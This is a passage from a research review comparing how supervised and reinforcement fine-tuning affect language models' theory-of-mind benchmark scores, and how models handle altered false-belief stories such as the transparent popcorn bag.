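The model's score on FANToM went from 0.3% to 0.2% after fine-tuning. Scores that low must come from a measure that requires every linked question to be right, so the model could have improved on single questions without changing its score. Sclar and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the training examples had at most 300.

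Length can't be the only problem with new formats, because a model can have trouble with a new type of question even when the conversations are like those it trained on. Sarangi and Salam (2025) found this with reinforcement fine-tuning in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. After training on FANToM's false-belief questions, their model did 2.1% worse on the questions that ask for a list of names.

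When Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM, its score on ToMATO fell from 67.5% to 56.8%. ToMATO uses conversations instead of OpenToM's stories and adds new kinds of mental state. The same model's score on ExploreToM barely changed, going from 62.0% to 63.5%.

The larger loss was on SocialIQa, a test of everyday social judgement, where the Llama model that had improved on every part of ToMATO fell from 63.9% to 46.7%. *ToMATO* interprets this as overfitting. The biggest change from training was the format, which went from long conversations to brief descriptions of an event. The situations were probably not the difficulty, since SocialIQa was one of the four unseen sources of scenarios on which the model had gained 23 points. The mental states were not entirely new either, because training had covered feelings and intentions. The trained model again had to answer without seeing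 the options, which may have lowered its score further.

None of these experiments varies only the kind of mental state, so they can't establish whether transferring to questions about feelings is harder than transferring to a new format. The drops in performance do show that fine-tuning can hurt a model on tasks unlike its training data.

Sclar and colleagues found that fine-tuning did little damage outside theory of mind. ExploreToM-8B scored 67% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, down from 69% before fine-tuning. It stayed at 96% on dialogue state tracking, the task of recording what a user has asked for over a conversation. The researchers expect that mixing some exam-style material into the training data would recover most of the two points lost on MMLU.

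### How much the distance explains

The table compares each model's score before and after training. All figures are percentages, and the FANToM rows count only complete sets of linked questions.

| What was new in the test | Training set | Test set | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | FANToM | FANToM, new topics | 0.1 | 53.7 | +54 |
| Topics | ToMATO | ToMATO, new sources | 44.8 | 67.9 | +23 |
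| Topics and speakers | Common-ToM | Common-ToM, new call | 60.6 | 64.0 | +3 |
| Source and wording | ExploreToM (Llama) | ToMi | 68 | 95 | +27 |
| Source and nesting | ExploreToM (Llama) | Hi-ToM | 30 | 59 | +29 |
| Source and nesting | ExploreToM (Qwen) | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 34.2 | −9 |
| Nesting | OpenToM, first-order | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7 | 65.3 | +20 |
| Source and type of story | ExploreToM (Llama) | BigToM | 75 | 81 | +6 |
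| Format and length | ExploreToM (Llama) | FANToM | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Format and mental states | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | −11 |
| Format and type of question | ToMATO | SocialIQa | 63.9 | 46.7 | −17 |

The difference between training and test items accounts for most of the pattern. Fine-tuning usually added 20 points or more when the test kept the training format, and added little or lowered scores when it didn't. Papers that disagree on whether fine-tuning generalizes or overfits are often describing different parts of this table.

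The variety of the training set also matters, because it determines which plots are new to the model. In the 2023 experiment, Curie trained on ToMi's few plots and then did badly on new ones. ExploreToM-8B trained on a wide range of plots and was tested on a narrow range that mostly fell within it. The training and test stories look about equally different in both experiments, but only Curie faced plots unlike any it had trained on.

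Similar wording doesn't guarantee a good result either. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 make tiny edits to test stories, such as changing "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer flipped. Their trained model fell from 83% to 66% on OpenToM and from 88% to 74% on ToMATO. These drops were larger than the drop for the model trained on videos when the setting changed from an apartment to outer space. Some of the edits left the right answer unclear, but the size of the drops suggests that the model was partly relying on cues the edits left unchanged.

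Both teams trained on ExploreToM and tested on Hi-ToM, yet Llama gained 29 points and Qwen lost 9. The distance between training and test data can't explain this difference. The base models differ, and the training data may too, since ExploreToM is a program that can produce many different sets of stories. Sclar and colleagues balanced the number of questions across types of story. Lu and colleagues left out ExploreToM's yes/no questions because early trials showed that their unbalanced answers kept models from learning to reason correctly. Zhong and colleagues, who attribute the drop to shortcuts in the stories, saw almost the same drop when they used reinforcement fine-tuning instead of supervised fine-tuning.

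## Reinforcement fine-tuning: three studies that disagree

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model the right answer but no method for reaching it, while reinforcement fine-tuning leaves the model to find its own method. Reinforcement fine-tuning had already improved models at mathematics and coding, sometimes on problems unlike those used in training. Researchers hoped that rewarding a model for reasoning its way to the right answer would teach it to track who saw what, which would help with any false-belief story.

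Three teams tested reinforcement fine-tuning on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and came to different conclusions. Sarangi and Salam, in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found almost no transfer to new datasets. Lu and colleagues did find transfer, but supervised fine-tuning usually did as well or better. Zhong and colleagues found that reinforcement fine-tuning transferred better than supervised fine-tuning, as long as the training stories had no shortcuts.

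### How the training works

In all three studies, a simple program scored responses on whether the answer was correct and in the required format, not on the quality of the reasoning. Sarangi and Salam gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the format. Lu and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and subtracted 2 for a wrong one, then added 1 point if the format was right or subtracted 1 if it was wrong.

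Lu's and Zhong's teams turned these rewards into training with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the AI company DeepSeek. "Policy" is the technical term for how a model chooses its output. For each training question, GRPO works like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times (8 in Zhong's study, 16 in Lu's). It picks its words partly at random, so the responses differ.
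2. The program gives each response *i* a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the response's advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It caps the size of each adjustment, and it can also penalize the model for drifting too far from where it started.

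Suppose a model answers the question about Sally and the milk eight times, always in the right format, and gives the correct answer, "fridge", twice. Under Zhong's scheme of one point for the format and one for the answer, the two correct responses get 2 points each and the other six get 1 each. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

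Training then makes everything in the two correct responses more likely, including any bad reasoning. If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already does some of the time.

Sarangi and Salam used a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with those for a whole batch of questions. The choice of algorithm probably matters little, since Zhong and colleagues' scores changed by less than two points when they replaced GRPO with two newer alternatives.

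### High scores that did not carry over

Sarangi and Salam took 900 training questions each from Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. They trained seven models: one on each dataset, one on each pair and one on all three. They used OpenToM only for testing.

The models did well on the benchmarks they were trained on. Training on FANToM raised the FANToM score from 27.0% to 91.5%. Guessing would score 50% on these two-choice questions, so the untrained model must usually have chosen the wrong answer. Some of the gain may come from reversing that bias, although Sarangi and Salam added true-belief and factual questions to the training set to make such shortcuts less rewarding. Supervised fine-tuning had produced a similar jump with Flan-T5-XL in 2023.

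On OpenToM, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason first. With 600 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so all seven results are consistent with no change. The model trained on all three datasets scored 59.4%, so more varied training data didn't help either.

Some scores fell. The model trained on ExploreToM dropped from 27.0% to 14.5% on FANToM and from 44.4% to 37.1% on Hi-ToM.

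In a revised version published a year later, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, Sarangi and Salam (2026) keep their main conclusion but word it more cautiously. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind described above.) In 2025 they described scores on unfamiliar datasets as flat throughout training. They now report that some scores improved, but at unpredictable points in training, and that these improvements did not extend to other unfamiliar benchmarks. A researcher who happened to save the model at a good moment could therefore report transfer that a slightly longer or shorter run would not have shown.

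### The inverted difficulty curve

The clearest sign of a problem came from Hi-ToM, whose questions nest up to four beliefs. People find deeper nesting harder, and the untrained model generally did worse on it too. Sarangi and Salam trained more models on selected orders of question, each with 900 examples, and tested them on all four orders. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Orders in training | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
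|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First and second | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model in the bottom row did better as the questions got harder, and did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never trained on. That would be very strange if it were working through the beliefs one at a time, because someone who can work out what Anne thinks Noah thinks Emma thinks Sally thinks should have no trouble working out what Anne thinks.

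The results of the model trained only on fourth-order questions are even harder to explain as reasoning. It got 85.8% of those questions right, but its first-order score fell by about half. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had learned patterns in Hi-ToM's templates that become more useful at higher orders. Zhong and colleagues saw the same inversion when they trained on Hi-ToM, which led them to the simple rule that answers nearly all of its third- and fourth-order questions.

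Training on first- and second-order questions produced a more believable result. The model improved by more than 28 points on both of the deeper orders but still scored lower on them than on the shallower ones. The scores alone don't show whether it learned something about nesting or part of the same pattern.

### Transfer by both methods, with and without reasoning

Lu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on their mixture of Hi-ToM-style and ExploreToM questions. Two of the models have 7 billion parameters, and one of those, 7B-1M, can take much longer inputs. They applied reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning to each model separately, so the two methods can be compared directly.

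Reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning both produced large gains on tests outside the training set. On ToMi, the standard 7B model scored 74.0% with reinforcement and 80.9% with supervision. On fourth-order questions, it scored 82.8% with reinforcement and 94.0% with supervision. Across five models and five tests, supervised fine-tuning had the higher score in 18 of 25 comparisons, often by a small margin. The supervised results held up even when Lu and colleagues cut the training set from 3,200 questions to 800.

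The one serious drawback of supervised training was that scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell almost to zero, while reinforcement left them about where they had been. The supervised models had trained on answers alone, so they may have stopped writing out the steps needed to solve such problems.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote before answering. After reinforcement fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses were 88.4% shorter on average, but its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The two smallest models often repeated their final answer or copied the structure of the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and report it in all their models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. The 7-billion-parameter models' responses stayed about the same length.

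This outcome is unsurprising given the reward. A one-word justification gets the same reward as a careful one if both end in the right answer, and a small model that reasons badly has more chances to abandon the right answer when it reasons at length.

Short responses are not a problem in themselves, and long ones can be a bad sign. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often makes responses much shorter without reducing accuracy, and that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that the mistakes of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, on Hi-ToM are concentrated in very long responses, of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

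The quality of the models' reasoning is better evidence than its length. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the reasoning for coherence and for accuracy about the story, on a scale from 0 to 1. With reinforcement, the 7B-1M model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.72, and the 3B model's rose from 0.42 to 0.60 even though its responses became shorter. "Collapse" fairly describes the two smallest models, but it is an odd description of the 3B model given this improvement.

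Lu and colleagues also gave the models' reasoning on fourth-order questions to GPT-4o-mini, which scored 30.5% by itself. With the reasoning from 7B-1M, it scored 91.8%, or 77.3% without the concluding sentence. With the 3B model's reasoning, it scored 76.2%, or 55.8% without the conclusion. The larger model's reasoning evidently contained something useful, but not necessarily sound reasoning about beliefs, since a model that followed a shortcut and mentioned the right container along the way would also have helped GPT-4o-mini.

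### Training on stories without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues suspected that the training data was the real problem, so they ran the same comparison on ExploreToM, where their audit had found shortcuts, and on datasets that had passed the audit, including OpenToM and ToMATO.

They compared supervised fine-tuning with two versions of reinforcement, one in which the model wrote out its reasoning and one in which it answered directly. Training on ExploreToM gave these results, in percentages:

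| Training on ExploreToM | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

Every method raised ExploreToM scores above 93% and lowered Hi-ToM scores by six to ten points. After training, ExploreToM scores were almost the same across model sizes, perhaps because even a small model can learn a simple rule.

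On OpenToM, the 7B model's score rose from 46.4% to 83.1% with supervision, 78.7% with reinforcement but no reasoning, and 89.1% with both reinforcement and reasoning. Most of the advantage of reinforcement with reasoning over supervision came from second-order questions (87.7% against 77.3%), and the rest came from questions about characters' attitudes (76% against 65%). Those two methods tied at 95.0% on first-order questions.

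Zhong and colleagues then tested how far this training carried:

- **Deeper nesting.** After training only on OpenToM's first-order questions, the reinforcement model scored 74.3% on second-order ones and the supervised model 65.3%. On ToMATO the gap was smaller, at 84.8% against 81.7%.
- **New settings.** They had GPT-5 move OpenToM's household stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport without changing who knew what. The supervised model fell from 83.1% to 76.0%, and the reinforcement model only from 89.1% to 88.2%. In the test that replaced an apartment with places such as outer space, the reinforcement model fell from 83.3% to 80.9%, about a third of the supervised model's drop.
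- **New datasets.** After training on OpenToM, the reinforcement model scored 70.4% on ToMATO, up from 67.5%, and 71.0% on ExploreToM, up from 62.0%. The supervised model got 56.8% and 63.5%.

The model trained on first-order questions scored 95.0% on those and about 21 points lower on second-order ones, so the curve was not inverted here. This drop is to be expected if nesting beliefs is hard and the model has only partly learned to do it.

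Training also changed the logical consistency of the written reasoning, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated out of ten. The average rating rose from 4.2 to 8.3 after training on OpenToM and fell from 4.5 to 1.0 after training on ExploreToM. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% when Zhong and colleagues gave it the OpenToM-trained model's reasoning without the final answer.

### Why the results differ

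All three teams trained the same 7B model, so model size can't explain the disagreement. The table shows the model's results on unfamiliar tests as percentages. Sarangi and Salam did not test supervised fine-tuning.

| Study | Training set | Test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| Lu | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | Hi-ToM, fourth-order | 28.8 | 94.0 | 82.8 |
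| Sarangi | Hi-ToM | Hi-ToM, fourth-order | 34.2 | – | 94.2 |
| Sarangi | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 44.4 | – | 37.1 |
| Zhong | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 34.2 | 35.3 |
| Sarangi | Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM | OpenToM | 59.2 | – | 59.4 |
| Zhong | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| Zhong | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

When two teams ran nearly the same experiment, their results almost matched. Training on Hi-ToM produced very high scores on its fourth-order questions, and training on ExploreToM alone lowered Hi-ToM scores by seven or eight points. Lu's positive findings come from the easiest tests in the table, on stories much like the training ones. Lu's team didn't test conversations or stories about characters' preferences, where Sarangi and Salam found no transfer.

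*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why supervised fine-tuning can do well on such tests. In a simplified mathematical model of training, it generalizes to new problems if the methods they require were common enough in the training examples, and it gets at most half of them right if those methods were rare. That fits Lu's results. The same proof shows reinforcement fine-tuning generalizing in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with Sarangi and Salam's flat scores on OpenToM.

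Sarangi and Salam's results differ less from those of Zhong and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Zhong and colleagues count a 2.9-point gain on ToMATO as transfer, while Sarangi and Salam count their best model's 2.6-point gain on OpenToM as no significant improvement. Zhong's figure deserves slightly more confidence because it is an average of three training runs. Zhong and colleagues also report a larger gain of nine points on ExploreToM, but they had flagged that dataset for shortcuts, which could explain some of the gain. The two teams also tested transfer in opposite directions, Sarangi and Salam to OpenToM and Zhong and colleagues from it. Neither team has shown that the other's experiment would fail to replicate.

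The apparent benefit of training depends heavily on the prompt given to the untrained model. Sarangi and Salam tested their untrained model with and without an instruction to reason first. On FANToM questions that ask for a list of names, it scored 43.0% with the instruction and 29.6% without it, while the seven trained models scored between 40.9% and 45.9%. The trained models all seem to have learned a new format when compared with the plain prompt, but little when compared with the reasoning prompt.

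This also makes gains hard to compare across studies. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.2% on Hi-ToM in Lu's study and 43.6% in Zhong's. On OpenToM's first-order questions about an object's exact location, it scored 48% in Zhong's study and 76% or more in Sarangi and Salam's. The samples and story lengths may have differed, but a gap of at least 28 points is larger than most of the training effects in dispute. If Zhong's prompt or samples lowered the untrained model's score, some of the improvement in that study may come from the model learning how to respond to the prompt.

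Zhong's two models also differed in more than their training method, because the reinforcement model wrote out its reasoning and the supervised model answered directly. Without written reasoning, reinforcement did slightly worse than supervision on both OpenToM and ToMATO. Zhong and colleagues rightly conclude that the benefit comes from combining reinforcement with reasoning. They didn't try supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, because good examples are expensive to collect, and they didn't include reinforcement without reasoning when they tested transfer from OpenToM to new datasets. The supervised model's loss of 11 points on ToMATO could therefore come partly from having learned to answer without reasoning first, as Lu's supervised models apparently did in mathematics.

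The difference between Lu's and Zhong's ratings of their models' reasoning remains unexplained. Lu's 7B-1M model wrote better reasoning after training on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, both of which Zhong's team flagged in its audit, while Zhong's model wrote much worse reasoning after training on ExploreToM alone. The two teams used different judges and test questions, and nobody has rated both sets of responses by the same method.

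### Training models to state a rule

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, October 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. In this study, models wrote one if-then rule before answering instead of reasoning freely. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk while she is busy. A suitable rule would be "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, then she will use it for the latte."

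They trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters on Hi-ToM, ToMi, BigToM and OpenToM. The average scores were:

| Method | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 45.5 |
| No training, prompted to state a rule | 52.4 |
| Supervised, rule and answer | 61.4 |
| Supervised, answer only | 66.7 |
| Reinforcement, free reasoning | 67.0 |
| Reinforcement, rule | 74.2 |

Supervised training on written rules produced worse results than supervised training on answers alone. GPT-5 mini wrote the rules, and the smaller models may have learned to imitate their form without learning to use them. The result suggests that training on written reasoning would not necessarily have helped Zhong's supervised model catch up, though one-sentence rules are a limited test of that.

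Reinforcement with free reasoning scored only slightly higher on average than plain supervised fine-tuning. With the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning scored higher on Hi-ToM and ToMi, and reinforcement scored higher on BigToM and OpenToM. This is consistent with Zhong's argument that shortcuts favour supervised fine-tuning, since their audit flagged Hi-ToM and ToMi for shortcuts but not OpenToM. The 14B results don't fit this pattern, because reinforcement scored higher only on Hi-ToM, one of the flagged datasets.

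These results are all in-domain, because Oh and colleagues trained and tested on different questions from the same four benchmarks. The 7.2-point advantage of rules over free reasoning therefore does not show whether rules help with new kinds of story. As in the other studies, the reward does not check whether a rule is true or whether the model used it. When Oh and colleagues gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer lowered its accuracy, and rules from larger models mostly raised it.

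Oh and colleagues' Hi-ToM scores are also puzzling. After reinforcement with free reasoning, their 7B model reached 46.1%, compared with about 83% in both Lu's and Sarangi's studies. Shorter training may partly explain the gap. Oh and colleagues made two passes over 720 Hi-ToM questions, while Sarangi and Salam made up to ten passes over 900.

### Newer and larger models

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. The most informative follow-up on newer models is *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on just 700 questions. Experts wrote the questions to defeat shortcuts, for example by adding changes that a character doesn't see. The researchers then tested the models on six other benchmarks.

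When trained with a reward for correct answers but none for the quality of the reasoning, the 8B model improved on all six benchmarks. Its score rose from 55.0% to 62.3% on Hi-ToM and from 61.8% to 94.3% on SimpleToM, which tests whether a model can use a character's mental state to predict behaviour. The 4B model improved from 54.1% to 89.6% on SimpleToM but got worse on three of the six benchmarks, including Hi-ToM.

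This is better evidence of transfer than any of the three Qwen2.5 studies provides, and it supports Zhong's view that which training questions are used matters more than how many. However, all the benchmarks are multiple-choice, like the training questions, and there was no supervised model for comparison. The 8B model gained 20 points on MotiveBench, a test about people's motives, but before training it had scored higher with its reasoning mode switched off, and half of the gain only made up that difference.

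Wu and colleagues then added rewards for reasoning in a sensible order, staying true to the story and keeping to a reasonable length. With all of these, the 4B model improved on all six benchmarks, and its Hi-ToM score rose to 65.8% instead of falling. In a hand-checked sample, the model rewarded only for its answers often gave answers that were more accurate than the reasoning leading up to them, as one would expect from that reward.

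Reinforcement fine-tuning on video has so far produced results closer to Sarangi and Salam's. In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B video-capable version of Qwen2.5 on first-person clips. Ordinary GRPO raised its score from 54.7% to 82.7% on clips from the same collection, but only from 51.7% to 52.5% on a different one, a gain of one correct answer out of 120. They then added a reward that the model earned only if it answered correctly more often with the frames in order than with them shuffled, to prevent it from relying on a single telling action. The score on the other collection rose to 57.5%, seven more correct answers than before training.

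There is no clean comparison yet for larger models. *ZenGen* (2026) reports that models of 27 and 32 billion parameters improved after training across five tests of social understanding. The training combined supervised fine-tuning, imitation of another model's outputs and reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

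## Altered-story tests of models that were not trained on the task

Models not trained on a theory-of-mind dataset can also pass the standard stories but fail slightly altered versions. Researchers found this in early 2023, within weeks of a prominent claim that language models had acquired theory of mind on their own. Newer models handle many of the altered stories, but two of the changes that made GPT-4 fail in 2023 also made nearly every model fail in a January 2026 study.

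### Popcorn in a transparent bag

The psychologist Michal Kosinski made the claim after giving language models 40 false-belief stories. Half were moved-object stories like the Sally-Anne test, and half involved a mislabelled container. In one of the container stories, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. Someone who has never seen the bag finds it and reads the label, so they should believe it contains chocolate.

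Kosinski reported an average score of 93% for GPT-3.5. He compared the best models to nine-year-old children and suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text. Shapira, Levy and colleagues reran his code for *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) and got 85% or 87.5%, depending on how they counted one answer in an unexpected format. A bigger problem was that all 40 stories involved a false belief, so a program with two rules, "repeat the label" and "name the object's first location", would have scored 100%.

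Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories that reversed the right answer. In the popcorn story, he made the bag transparent, so anyone looking at it could see the popcorn despite the "chocolate" label. The model, a version of GPT-3, still predicted that the person would believe the bag was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when the person couldn't read.

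In other versions, a trusted friend tells the person what is in the bag, or the person wrote the label. Ullman also changed the moved-object stories by making the containers transparent, putting the object on top of them instead of inside, having someone tell the owner about the move, or asking where the person who moved the object would look. The character asked about knows the truth in all of these versions, so they are true-belief stories that look like false-belief ones.

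### Stress tests on GPT-4

Shapira and colleagues expanded Ullman's examples into a larger test, with up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories. For the moved-object stories, the table shows how often GPT-4 correctly answered questions about the character's belief.

| Change to the story | Right answer | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | first location | 97.5 |
| Someone tells the owner about the move | new location | 83.3 |
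| The question is about the person who moved the object | new location | 68.8 |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | new location | 0 |
| The containers are transparent | new location | 0 |

GPT-4 can't have named the first location every time, because it would then have scored zero on all four kinds of altered story. It usually accounted for what a character had been told, but not for what the character could see.

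An older GPT-3 model did better on three of the four alterations, scoring 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with the object on top. This doesn't mean it understood the stories better, because Sap and colleagues had found that GPT-3 tended to choose whichever location the story mentioned last. A model that did this would do well on many altered stories and badly on the originals.

The set had only 73 moved-object stories, 20 of them Kosinski's originals, which leaves about 13 for each alteration. A score of 68.8% on so few stories is imprecise, but a score of zero points to a consistent error, and Shapira and colleagues got similar answers when they repeated the test. Their prompts also included one solved ToMi example to show the format, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

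They suggest two reasons for the failures. People seldom write down the obvious, so the training data may contain many more stories about mistaken beliefs than about someone who sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail as important, including a label that no longer matters.

ChatGPT could fail even a plain true-belief story. In one example, Natalie puts a ring in box A, Michal moves it to box B, and Natalie never leaves the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move, though nothing in the story suggests that she missed it.

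Shapira and colleagues also tested 15 models zero-shot on six datasets, and none did well on all of them. GPT-4 scored 94% on short problems about the behaviour of animated triangles and circles. It scored 43% on a test of what follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen", less than the 63% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

GPT-4's fall from 97.5% to zero is larger than any of fine-tuned Curie's drops on its new plots. A model can therefore be very brittle without fine-tuning on the task, but the two experiments used different stories, so they don't show which kind of model is more brittle in general.

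### Reasoning models on new alterations

Ullman's stories have been online since 2023, so later models may have trained on them. Ian de Haan, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn therefore wrote new stories on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested four reasoning models, including Claude, which they also tested with its reasoning switched off. Each story had two questions, and each answer earned full, half or no marks. The table shows the marks as percentages.

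| What the character can see or know | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled box is see-through | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| He can't read the road sign | 100 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| A friend has told him to ignore the label | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| He wrote the wrong label himself | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
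| Someone has told him about the move | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The object is now in an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The object is now on top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first five stories, the reasoning models scored between 85% and 100%, and Claude without reasoning scored 70%. All of them scored 100% on first-order Sally-Anne stories, so those stories alone would not have shown an advantage for reasoning. The gap was smaller on a set of unaltered stories with more deeply nested mental states, where Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without.

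The advantage on altered stories is real but rests on only one story for each alteration. Claude without reasoning also never scored zero on those five stories. It lost marks for half-right answers, including some it corrected when asked to explain them. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude first answered that Jake would believe the box contained Nike shoes, but switched to toys when asked "Why?"

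De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models better at finding an answer they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. The Jake example supports this only weakly, because the user's follow-up question may have worked as a hint. Claude's second reply began by telling the user they were right to question the first.

The bottom two rows use the same changes that reduced GPT-4's score to zero in 2023. In the suitcase story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. When Adu comes back into the room, the flower is in plain view. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because a reader has to picture the scene to see why the change matters.

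The story may be partly to blame, since it states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away and doesn't mention him looking around the room. A careful reader could reasonably answer "the chest", and de Haan and colleagues report no human answers for comparison. The road-sign story has a similar flaw, since it asks which way a driver will turn when he can't read the only sign. GPT-5 lost all its marks in that story on this question.

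### Whether reasoning helps in general

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* seems to contradict de Haan and colleagues. It compares reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, and finds no consistent advantage for reasoning. It uses the standard benchmarks Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states and mostly avoids nested beliefs. The table shows how many percentage points the reasoning model scored above or below the similar model.

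| Reasoning model and its counterpart | ToMBench | ToMATO | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | +2.1 | −0.5 | +14.0 |
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | +0.6 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | +3.8 | −3.3 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | +2.1 | −1.8 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on and off | +5.5 | −5.7 | −7.7 |

The two studies mostly measured different things. De Haan and colleagues tested whether a small change to a short story causes a model to make mistakes, while these benchmarks measure average accuracy, often on long conversations or deeply nested beliefs. A model could handle altered stories more reliably than another model and still score lower on ToMATO.

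The studies agree where they overlap. ToMBench's belief questions are the closest match to de Haan's stories, and the reasoning model did better on them in all five pairs. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.2%. But V3 did better on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, scoring 60.8% to R1's 19.6%.

Some of the losses on Hi-ToM may come from the test's settings. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens for models that allowed it. R1's mistakes cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length at which that limit would cut off an English response. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and give an answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They interpret this as evidence that long reasoning does harm, but the score would also rise if the 2,048-token limit had been cutting the model off before it could answer.

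A model that copes well with a changed story can still be sensitive to a change in the question's format. Hi-ToM questions come with a long list of possible answers, 15 in one example. Removing the list raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%, while the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The reasoning models had apparently been trying to justify each option instead of working out the answer from the story.

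### Seeing and knowing

A model that fails the transparent-bag story may be able to reason about beliefs but lack a piece of common sense. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story one step at a time to find out where models go wrong, and found that models often don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model that doesn't make this inference would assume the person doesn't know about the popcorn, and "chocolate" would be the correct answer under that assumption.

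Results from *CogToM* suggest that models still have difficulty connecting what people see with what they know. *CogToM* tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task adapted from psychology. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. But GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests whether a model understands that people learn things by perceiving them. It scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, although children master that one later.

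The median score was about 20% on tasks about what someone else perceives, although human annotators rarely disagreed about the answers. Some of these tasks require imagining a scene from another angle, so they also test spatial reasoning.

*CogToM* prompted models to answer without reasoning, which probably lowered some scores. GPT-5.1 helped write the stories for most of the tasks, which could have made them easier or harder for GPT-5.1 than for other models. The newest models in the comparison date from late 2025, so the scores don't describe the best models available now.

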